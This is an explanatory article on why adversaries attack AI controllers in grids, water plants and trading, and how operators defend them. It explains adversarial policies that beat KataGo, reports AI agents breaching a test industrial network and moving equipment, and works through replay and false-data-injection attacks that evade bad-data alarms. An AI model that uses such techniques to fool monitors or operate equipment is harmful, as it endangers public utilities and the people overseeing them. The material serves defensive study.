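# AI controllers in critical infrastructure and automated trading: why adversaries exploit them and how they are defended

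## What is an AI controller, and where is one used in infrastructure and trading?

An AI controller is a learned model whose output changes a physical process or a market position, either directly or through a person who usually follows it. For example, it may determine the water temperature in a cooling plant or buy and sell shares for a customer. Engineers and traders automated this kind of work long before machine learning, using rules that people wrote. A learned model is instead fitted to data, and even its makers may not know what it will do with an input unlike anything in that data. Because the output moves electricity, water or money, an outsider who can influence the input may be able to profit. The security of AI controllers therefore draws on control engineering and finance as well as computer security.

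### The control loop

A controller repeatedly measures, decides and acts. In a tank that supplies a town with water, for example, a sensor might read the level as 2.7 metres. The target is 3 metres, so the controller switches on a pump. When the reading reaches 3.2 metres, it switches the pump off. The controller relies entirely on the sensor, so if the reading sticks at 2.7 metres, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

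A program that keeps a $1 million portfolio half in shares and half in cash runs the same loop. It reads the latest prices and finds that the shares are now worth $520,000, while the cash is still $500,000. It sells $10,000 of the shares, which brings both halves to $510,000, then reads the prices again. An engineer can calculate how far an hour of pumping will raise the level in the tank, but the effect of a sale is harder to predict because it depends on how other traders respond, and many of those traders are programs too.

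NIST, the US standards institute, defines the engineers' terms in its 2023 guide to industrial security. The process is the part of a system that produces the output, and the controller is the part that keeps the output to specification. In an open loop, fixed settings control the output, as with a pump on a timer. In a closed loop, the output feeds back into the input, as with the tank. In manual mode, people control the system entirely.

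"Closed loop" also has a narrower meaning, that the controller's output takes effect without a person approving it. This sense matters more for AI security. The opposite is advisory use, where the model recommends an action and a person either carries it out or rejects it. The distinction is blurry in practice, because an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation does little more than delay the action.

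The rule by which a controller turns what it observes into an action is its policy. An engineer can write the tank's policy in one line. A learned policy could also take in the weather forecast, the price of electricity and last week's demand, and run the pump at night when power is cheap. One common way to obtain such a policy is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, or studies records of past ones, and shifts the policy towards those that earned a higher numerical reward. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formulation. A policy π maps each state *s* (here, the measurements) to an action *a*, or to probabilities over actions. Each step *t* yields a reward $r_t$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

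$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where *T* is the number of steps considered and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The choice of reward needs care. If the tank's reward counted only the electricity bill, the best policy would be never to pump at all, so designers add constraints such as a minimum water level.

### Inside an industrial site

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. At the lowest level, sensors take measurements and actuators, such as valves and motors, move things. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer close to the machinery, reads the sensors and drives the actuators, usually by simple fixed logic. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many such devices and sends commands back to them from a control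 room. According to NIST, SCADA systems are typically used in electricity and water networks, where substations and pumping stations are far apart. Operators work through screens called human-machine interfaces, and a database called a historian stores the readings.

Engineers often sort these parts by the Purdue model, which divides a site into layers, from the equipment at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, gives examples of AI at each level.

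| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI, established or potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of training data for models higher up |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models on some newer devices, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
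| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and production management systems | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes; threat detection across plant and office data |

Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the entries are advisory, such as alerts, forecasts and recommendations. At level 1, however, a model that balances loads from inside a local controller acts on the equipment with no person in between. CISA lists established and potential uses together, so the table shows where AI can be used but not how much of it is in operation.

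### AI control of physical equipment today

The best-documented case of closed-loop control by a learned policy is in cooling. Luo and colleagues describe live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other was a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each had a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. A rule-based program normally runs such a plant by switching machines on and off and giving them setpoints, the target values that simpler controllers then hold. In the experiments, a learned policy made those choices instead. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and returned 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

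At each step, the software samples about 100,000 combinations of permitted settings. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within bounds. The software discards every combination that seems likely to break a bound. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks' predictions differ. Occasionally it favours a setting with uncertain predictions, in order to learn from the result. The networks retrain daily on all the data collected so far, including the results of settings the software chose earlier.

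To make the comparison fair, the team alternated days between the learned policy and Trane's rules. Energy use fell by about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex. The policy's outputs, which the team calls "recommendations", went to the building's management software, not a human operator. That software ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it on. The policy could also hand control back to the old rules when it had no safe action left, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The bounds inside the learned part were weaker, because Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements. Their design respects those limits only if the networks predict correctly.

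It is less clear how widely this kind of control is used. The survey treats the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues, citing work from 2018, say their algorithm resembles the one that controls cooling in Google's own data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count those data centres as confirmed uses of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out predictive control, in which a model forecasts the plant's behaviour and an optimiser plans against the forecast. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller that learned a linear model of a large commercial data centre through random but safe trials, then used it to set fan speeds and water flow for the server floors. The label matters little for security, because both designs use a learned model to set the equipment, and a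 false measurement would lead either one to choose the wrong settings.

Much less public information is available about AI controllers in power grids and water systems. For a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Crichton, Ji and colleagues reviewed US agency reports and research literature in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024). They found no explicit example of generative AI in OT and only limited adoption of older kinds of AI, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment. Their sources on water mentioned no current or near-term use of AI in OT. In energy, real-time control with humans in the loop was under consideration.

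This is weak evidence of absence. Many of the reports did not specify the kind of AI or whether it was in use or only planned, and the energy, water and finance sectors contain thousands of organisations. Some of the literature described prototypes, such as an irrigation controller that its developers built from real-world data but never tried in a field. The review is also two years old. By December 2025, CISA was reporting that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency. These predictions are only advice until something acts on them. The 2024 review did not cover traffic control, and it is even harder to establish how much of that runs on learned policies.

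### Orders, order books and trading programs

Most stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order sets a price and stays in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices on offer. Suppose the book holds 200 shares for sale at $10.00 and 500 at $10.03. A market order to buy 400 shares takes the first 200 at $10.00 and the rest at $10.03. The lowest offer is now $10.03, and every program that monitors the book receives that price as its next measurement.

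In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the timing, price or size of orders. Some programs split a large purchase into small pieces to avoid pushing the price up. Others, called market makers, continuously post offers to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Many follow fixed rules and involve no learning. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes a three-layer design in which fast, predictable engines execute trades, learning systems tune the engines' parameters within set limits, and language-model agents advise the human traders who supervise the whole system. This is an opinion about good design rather than a survey of practice, but it shows how one trading desk can contain both closed-loop and advisory AI.

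A "trading agent" now commonly means a program built on a language model that reads market data and text, such as news, company filings or social media posts, and then places or proposes orders. A conventional algorithm takes in numbers from a few feeds, most of them from exchanges, while a language-model agent can also act on text that anyone might have written.

### AI in trading today

Professional firms appear to be cautious. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, "but that could change quickly". She drew on a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board, so her evidence is the industry's own account of itself. Traders were still doubtful in November, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St.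 Clair, 2026). They expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, and some of their superiors disagree with it. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, senior figures at the German bank DekaBank and the French asset manager BNPP AM identified hedging, risk-position management and bond markets as well suited to automation. One executive raised the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager.

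Retail brokers have moved faster. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) began to let customers connect outside AI agents to a dedicated account. The agent can spend only the money in that account, and the customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with a button. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and that its trading may be hard to stop in real time. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents. According to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*, Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services and Coinbase announced one in June, but older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE do not offer them.

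The number of Robinhood customers with agent accounts is small but growing. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts there by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had such accounts, or roughly 0.5% of that customer base, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, but a use may be only a price look-up. These figures do not measure how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

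In the same statement, the company announced agents inside its own app for customers with no technical knowledge. Customers must approve each trade by default, but they can turn this requirement off at any time, which switches the agent from advisory to closed-loop use. Members of the public can therefore now use closed-loop trading agents through small accounts, while large firms say they still use language-model agents mostly for research and support.

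### Accidental and induced faults

A controller can fail without being attacked. Its model can drift, which CISA describes as a gradual loss of accuracy when new data no longer resembles the training data, for instance after a plant changes its production process. It can also receive bad inputs from a clogged sensor or a news agency that misprints a figure. An induced fault is one that somebody causes deliberately by tampering with the inputs, the training data or the model itself. NIST lists hostile governments and disgruntled employees alongside natural disasters and human error because a site has to survive all of them.

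A controller may be unable to distinguish an accidental fault from an attack. If the tank's sensor reads 2.7 metres when the water stands at 3.5, the pump keeps running whether algae or an intruder caused the error. Over time, however, the patterns differ. Accidents happen regardless of their consequences. An operator can estimate their frequency from maintenance records and can expect that two independent sensors will seldom fail in the same direction in the same hour. An intruder picks the hour, may falsify both sensors, and can repeat whatever worked. If tests show that a controller errs on one input in ten thousand, that may be good enough for accidental faults, but it offers little protection against somebody who can search for an input that causes an error and supply it at will.

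## Why would anyone attack the AI controller?

Searching for an input that makes a controller fail takes time and money, and using that input is usually a crime. Most people who could carry out such an attack will try only if they expect to gain enough to justify the effort, expense and legal risk.

### A payoff formula

A simple formula for an attacker's expected gain is

$$p \cdot G - c - q \cdot L,$$

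where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *G* is what the attacker gains if it does, *c* is the cost of preparing and carrying it out, *q* is the chance that somebody catches the attacker, and *L* is the penalty in that case.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success and would bring in $2 million. It costs $50,000 to prepare and carries a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected gain is $200,000 minus $50,000 minus another $50,000, or $100,000, so the attack is worth trying. Now suppose the operator restricts the controller so that an attack is just as likely to succeed but would bring in only $300,000. The attacker now expects to lose $70,000. With the same odds and costs, the gain from a successful attack, *G*, has to exceed $1 million before an attack makes sense.

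One way to reduce *G* is to use hard limits, which are bounds on the model's actions set by simple code or hardware outside the model. *G* is higher when firms use the same model, because an input that fools one firm's controller may fool every other copy.

Cheaper tools help some attackers more than others. If *c* falls 90% to $5,000 in the capped example, the attacker still loses $25,000 on average because the expected penalty is $50,000. An attacker in a country that will not prosecute can ignore that penalty and gains an average of $25,000 from the same attack.

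The formula is crude because it covers only a single attempt and treats the terms as independent, although spending more on preparation usually raises *p*. Ten independent attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success, but each failure gives the defender another chance to notice. The real values of *p* and *q* are mostly unknown, so the formula is better for seeing whether a change encourages or discourages attacks than for predicting them.

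### Who gains, and how

In a market, one trader's mistake is often another trader's profit. If a trading agent pays $10.50 each for 100,000 shares worth $10 each, the seller makes $50,000. A rival who caused the mistake can be the seller and collect the money through the exchange's ordinary settlement. A rival who knows what the agent is about to buy can also profit without dealing with it directly, by buying first and selling at the higher price.

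A thief wants the contents of the account. The thief might trick an agent into buying a nearly worthless asset that the thief already holds. *G* is then whatever the agent can spend. Robinhood's agents can spend only the money in a dedicated account, so a thief would have to fool many of them to earn much.

Making a water tank overflow does not in itself earn an attacker money. An attacker on infrastructure needs a second step that turns physical disruption into something valuable, usually ransom, coercion or sabotage on behalf of a state. For an extortionist, *G* is what the operator will pay to restore service or avoid damage, and it grows with the cost of each hour of interruption. Cary and Cebul (2020) point out in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, may need only access to the network, whereas a precise physical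 effect takes far more preparation.

For a state, *G* is political or military and hard to price. Cary and Cebul describe how the Stuxnet operation, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, and how malware from Russian military intelligence blacked out Kyiv for several hours in 2016. Infrastructure attracts state hackers because even minor disruptions are highly visible, according to a Darktrace executive quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). A state's *L* is retaliation. Cary and Cebul report that after an Iranian attack on an Israeli water treatment plant in early 2020, Israel attacked the computers that ran an Iranian port.

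Markets and infrastructure overlap, so an attacker could profit directly from disrupting infrastructure. Electricity is traded, and someone who misled a grid controller might profit from the resulting price. An attacker could also bet against a utility's shares before disrupting it. Both schemes would leave a trading record for investigators to follow.

### Chance failures and induced failures

Operators tend to judge a controller by how often it fails. If a controller makes a decision every 4 seconds, or 21,600 a day, and gives a dangerous output in one state out of ten million, it will fail about once every 15 months, provided states turn up at random. If a wrong output does harm only during a two-hour evening peak, a harmful failure happens about once in 15 years, which an operator might reasonably accept.

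Neither figure applies to an attacker who can cause the dangerous state. The attacker can wait to do so until the evening peak on the coldest day of the year, or until the day after buying shares that will rise when the controller errs.

Even though bad states are rare, an attacker who can run a copy of the model on 10,000 states a second would find one in about 17 minutes on average by guessing at random. An attacker without a copy has to experiment on the real system, where each try takes 4 seconds and the operators can see it. Researchers therefore distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the attacker knows only roughly how the system works. With grey-box access, the attacker can run the model on chosen inputs, and with white-box access, the attacker also has the model's internal weights.

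*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses these levels to explain when one AI system is likely to exploit another. The risk depends on the attacking system's incentive and on its ability, which includes computing power and knowledge of the target. More broadly, the essay claims that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit any contemporary machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. Its main evidence is that image classifiers were still vulnerable in 2023, nearly a decade after researchers first described the problem, despite intense work on defences.

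That is a sweeping claim, and the essay concedes that most ordinary software has flaws too. But ordinary software has improved so much that most attackers can't find a serious vulnerability in a major operating system. Learned models might also become harder to attack as they become more capable. The clearest test of this so far has been in the board game Go.

### What the Go experiments found

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes the program stronger.

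Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had grey-box access, meaning it could query KataGo's network while planning but had no access to the weights. In the games, it could act only by placing stones or passing, like any player.

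The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the team added a hand-written rule against premature passing, the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The team then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. This one exploited a different weakness by steering KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo misjudged these circular groups so badly that its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often stayed that high until one move before the capture, which would have given an operator watching it almost no warning.

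This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacking program loses to human amateurs because it has learned to exploit one specific weakness in one kind of opponent.

The attack was also cheap to train compared with KataGo. It took about 14% as much computing, equivalent to running one data-centre chip for 2,223 days, which would cost around $53,000 at an assumed $1 per chip-hour. Once the weakness was known, an expert Go player on the team studied the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. KataGo's users had studied it closely since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw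 before.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version at 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach of continuing to add examples of known attacks to the training data. For the second, the team alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different design borrowed from image recognition, in case the fault lay in the type of neural network.

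New attackers beat all three. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training against the attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 512 | 91% (a new, non-cyclic attack) |
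| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with examples of both December attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. In the formula, a defender can raise *c* and lower *p*. But a determined attacker could train against the finished defence,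 and the 81% attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

The conference version of the paper by Tseng and colleagues came out in April 2025, and no later study of attacks on KataGo seems to have appeared. More recent work on other games also suggests that strong agents can be vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit them. For *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon, researchers trained programs to exploit four of their strongest agents, and each program won about 100% of its matches. One of the project's agents had won matches against a player good enough to qualify for the world championships. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for a digital card game that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers ran that test only once per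 defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated financial trading could have dire consequences.

It is debatable how far these results apply to power plants and trading firms. Go should favour the defender, because the rules are fixed, the attacker has few possible moves and the programs train against an opponent from the start. But a Go attacker makes half the moves in every game and can practise against an exact copy as often as it likes. Outsiders rarely have that much influence over a power plant, and many trading firms keep their models secret. The Go programs in these attacks were also frozen, while a real operator can change a controller after the first strange decision.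 Because of these differences, we cannot use the experiments to estimate *p* for a particular plant or trading desk, but they do show that excellent average performance does not guarantee safety against someone searching for the cases where a system fails.

### Cheaper attacks on industrial sites

Historically, the difficulty of attacking infrastructure gave it some protection. An intruder who wanted a particular physical effect needed the skills of both a hacker and an industrial engineer. Cary and Cebul explain that the attacker first has to break into the ordinary office network, then work out how the industrial process behind it works. Past attackers spent up to seven months inside a target before acting. Sites also differ so much, even within one company, that an attack built for one may not work at another.

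Even skilled attackers made mistakes. In 2014, malware collecting information at an industrial plant was reportedly detected after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi oil and gas plant made a programming error that caused the safety system to shut the plant down before they could do lasting damage. High costs and a low chance of success gave most criminals little reason to try.

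Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help mainly the most skilled attackers, who could use it to model a plant and rehearse an attack. They did not expect such models to help less skilled groups. By 2026, AI that writes code was having a more immediate effect, and it was helping people with less expertise.

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of industrial controllers in the United States. The scripts imitated legitimate monitoring tools and could read from and write to the controllers. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. Targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies.

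This field evidence shows preparation more than damage. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably exploring targets and testing their tools so they could cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies did not name a culprit. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) cites Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, as saying that attackers are now limited more by time than by expertise, and that the time they need is shrinking.

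Laboratory tests suggest that an attack could take very little time. In October 2026 the US consultancy Booz Allen reported on AI agents it had tested in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in all eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised network perimeter, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, but Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says that time also covers manipulating the equipment. Sixteen minutes is far shorter than seven months, but the two figures do not measure the same task. The months of preparation were for attacks on real, unfamiliar plants, while at least the 16-minute run began with the outer defences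 already breached.

Attackers can also get such results with a harness, which is software that wraps around a model and helps it through a task. Booz Allen had earlier compared 18 AI models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. According to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, a cheap harness then closed the gap. If that holds more generally, restricting access to the strongest model will do less to keep *c* high than the original ranking implied.

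Frenos found much larger differences between models when it tested planning alone. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the company gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to assemble complete attack plans. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, but three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Among open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, the best foreign model succeeded in 36% of attempts and the best American model in 5%. The test did not include carrying out the plans, which would add further chances to fail. Frenos used a simple harness, so a better one might have raised the scores.

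Both companies sell security services and benefit when customers worry, but their results agree with the agencies' account of what hackers are already doing. AI also gives security teams new ways to protect equipment that has always been difficult to secure, according to experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). Better monitoring could raise *q* while cheaper tools lower *c*, and it is unclear which effect will be larger. Small water utilities with few staff and old equipment are badly placed to benefit from better monitoring.

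### Are there easier ways in?

One objection to worrying about fooled models is that none of the hackers in the August advisory needed to fool one. They looked for devices that were reachable from the internet, had default or weak passwords, or were missing security updates. An attacker who can send commands straight to a pump has little reason to study how an AI controller decides when to run it.

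The incidents of 2026 support this objection for infrastructure. According to Greig, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions aimed at their industrial controllers in early August, allegedly by Iranian hackers. In some towns the intruders changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had also forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and skill these attacks require but had not fundamentally changed how hackers get in. No public account of either campaign describes anyone deceiving a learned model, although important details of the British case remain unknown.

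This fits the formula, since a sensible attacker compares routes and takes the one that pays best. The invented attack on the model was worth +$100,000. If a stolen password costs $5,000 and offers a 30% chance at the same $2 million, with a 10% risk of the $1 million penalty, that route is worth +$495,000, so the attacker would choose it over fooling the model. If the operator then fixes its passwords and the chance of success drops to 2%, the password route is worth −$65,000. Fooling the model is now the better option, even though the model hasn't changed. Basic security should still come first because it removes the cheapest attacks, but it may move some attackers on to the controller.

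The lack of recorded attacks on AI controllers in infrastructure is also weaker evidence than it looks. As of 2024, few such controllers seemed to be in use, so there was little to attack. A successful deception might also go unrecognised. Logs may show an intruder's unauthorised command, but a bad command that the controller issues because of a false reading comes from the usual source and can easily be mistaken for the result of a sensor fault or a modelling error. That would lower *q*, giving a patient attacker a reason to prefer deception even when a direct attack is possible.

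The two approaches can also be combined. Cary and Cebul distinguish between direct manipulation, where the intruder sends harmful commands, and indirect manipulation, where the intruder falsifies data so that the system or its operators issue the harmful commands. In their example, false pressure readings from a pipeline cause the controller to raise the pressure beyond safe levels. The controller need not use AI. An intruder might use a stolen password to reach the sensors, then falsify their readings so that the controller's response does the damage. If break-ins became easier, this kind of attack would too.

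The objection is much weaker in trading. Trading programs react to prices that other people's orders help to set, and language-model agents also read text from strangers. Outsiders can influence these inputs without a password or a break-in, so feeding a trading program misleading information may well be the easiest way for them to profit from it.

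## How can false readings mislead a controller in a power grid or water plant, and does robust training help?

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, is the best-known case of false readings hiding an attack on physical equipment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it, and excess pressure or the wrong speed can wreck them. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two separate attacks, one on the pressure and one on the rotor speed. In the pressure attack, the malware ran inside the controller, between the sensors and the controller's normal program. It recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the equipment. The normal program, the control-room screens and the software alarms all used the replayed values, so everything looked normal.

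Outsiders have had to infer the damage at Natanz from inspection records. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010, and treats Stuxnet as a possible cause. Officials close to the international inspectors said that up to 10% of this type of centrifuge broke each year in ordinary use. Staff who routinely replace broken machines have less reason to suspect sabotage.

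The controller at Natanz was a fixed program that responded correctly to the values it received. The same values would have misled a learned policy just as much. One remedy is to compare readings with one another, since an intruder who falsifies one sensor may be unable to reach the others that should agree with it. Grid operators have done this for decades.

### How a grid operator checks the meters

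A power grid has many meters, and their readings never agree perfectly. State estimation combines them into one best estimate of the grid's condition. The state, *x*, is a list of numbers from which an engineer can calculate everything else, chiefly the voltage at each bus. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. In a common simplified model, the meter readings *z* depend on the state as

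$$z = Hx + e.$$

Each row of the matrix *H* gives what one meter should read in a given state. The operator calculates *H* from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The last term, *e*, is measurement error.

Because there are more meters than unknowns, no single state fits every reading exactly. The operator therefore looks for the state with the smallest squared errors, usually giving more weight to accurate meters. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, use the same method for water networks and give the solution as

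$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z,$$

where *W* holds the weights. The residual is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies, $r = z - H\hat{x}$. A small residual is normal noise. If it exceeds a threshold, the operator concludes that at least one reading is bad and looks for the culprit.

Many decisions depend on the estimate. Kundur's lecture slides, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, show it being used to judge whether the grid is secure, which then informs preventive or emergency action. If the estimate is wrong, a sound procedure can still lead to a harmful action.

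Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way past this check. Suppose an attacker adds a list of changes *a* to the readings. If *a* has the form *Hc*, for any list of numbers *c*, the formula above moves the estimate from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$. The new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

which is exactly the old one. The attacker has shifted the estimate by *c*, and the alarm stays silent.

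The attack works because *Hc* is how the readings would have changed if the grid's true state had moved by *c*. The false readings therefore match a possible state of the grid, and the residual test checks only whether some possible state would produce them. Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that reinforce one another, but Liu and colleagues showed that these do not stop the attack either, because they also look for an unusual residual.

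### A toy case with three meters

Take a single unknown, the power *x* flowing along a line, in megawatts. A meter at each end of the line reads *x*, ignoring losses. A third meter reads the total for this line and an identical one beside it, which is 2*x*. With equal weights, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + 2z_3}{6}.$$

Suppose the true flow is 100 megawatts, and the operator's alarm sounds when the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds 5.

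| What the attacker alters | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Size | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 100, 200 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| First meter only | 112, 100, 200 | 102 | 10, −2, −4 | 11.0 | Yes |
| First two meters | 112, 112, 200 | 104 | 8, 8, −8 | 13.9 | Yes |
| All three, consistently | 112, 112, 224 | 112 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the attacker has used *c* = 12, so the changes are 12, 12 and 24. If the line's safe limit is 110 megawatts, the operator will cut the flow unnecessarily, perhaps by running a more expensive generator elsewhere. The attacker could also subtract, so that a line carrying 120 megawatts appeared to carry 100 and nobody intervened while it overheated.

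The threshold allows for noise, so an attacker can make small changes undetected even without coordinating them across meters. Adding 5 to the first meter alone gives a residual of about 4.6, just under the threshold. But that moves the estimate by less than one megawatt, so it would rarely be worth doing.

### Which meters to protect

In the toy case, the attacker has to change all three meters to keep the readings consistent. Protecting any one of them is enough to expose the attack, as the third row of the table shows for the last meter. Protecting a meter means making sure its readings arrive unaltered, for example by authenticating the data and guarding the equipment.

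The operator has to protect more meters when the grid has more state variables. An attacker who cannot touch the protected meters must choose a *c* that leaves their readings unchanged. If those meters are enough to determine the whole state, the only such *c* is zero, and no hidden attack of this kind is possible. A grid with 200 state variables therefore needs at least 200 protected meters. Their placement also matters, because two meters at opposite ends of one line count as only one. Protecting fewer meters still helps, because it reduces the number of states the attacker can fake and may force them to alter more of the remaining meters.

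The attacker also needs a lot of access and knowledge. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the grid's current configuration and could manipulate meters in physically protected places such as substations. The configuration changes whenever operators switch a line in or out. In the toy case, an attacker who wrongly believed that the second line was out of service would add 12 to every meter. The resulting readings of 112, 112 and 212 would produce a residual of about 6.9 and trigger the alarm. Real grids are also nonlinear, so the right changes depend on the grid's current state, which the attacker must also estimate.

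### False readings in water networks

In water systems, the simplest attack needs only one sensor. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes such an attack on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real tanks and pumps. The attacker makes a tank's level sensor read too high, so the controller keeps pumping water out until the tank is empty, which can burn out the pump. A flow meter on the outlet could expose the false reading, because it would show water leaving a tank whose reported level never ran low.

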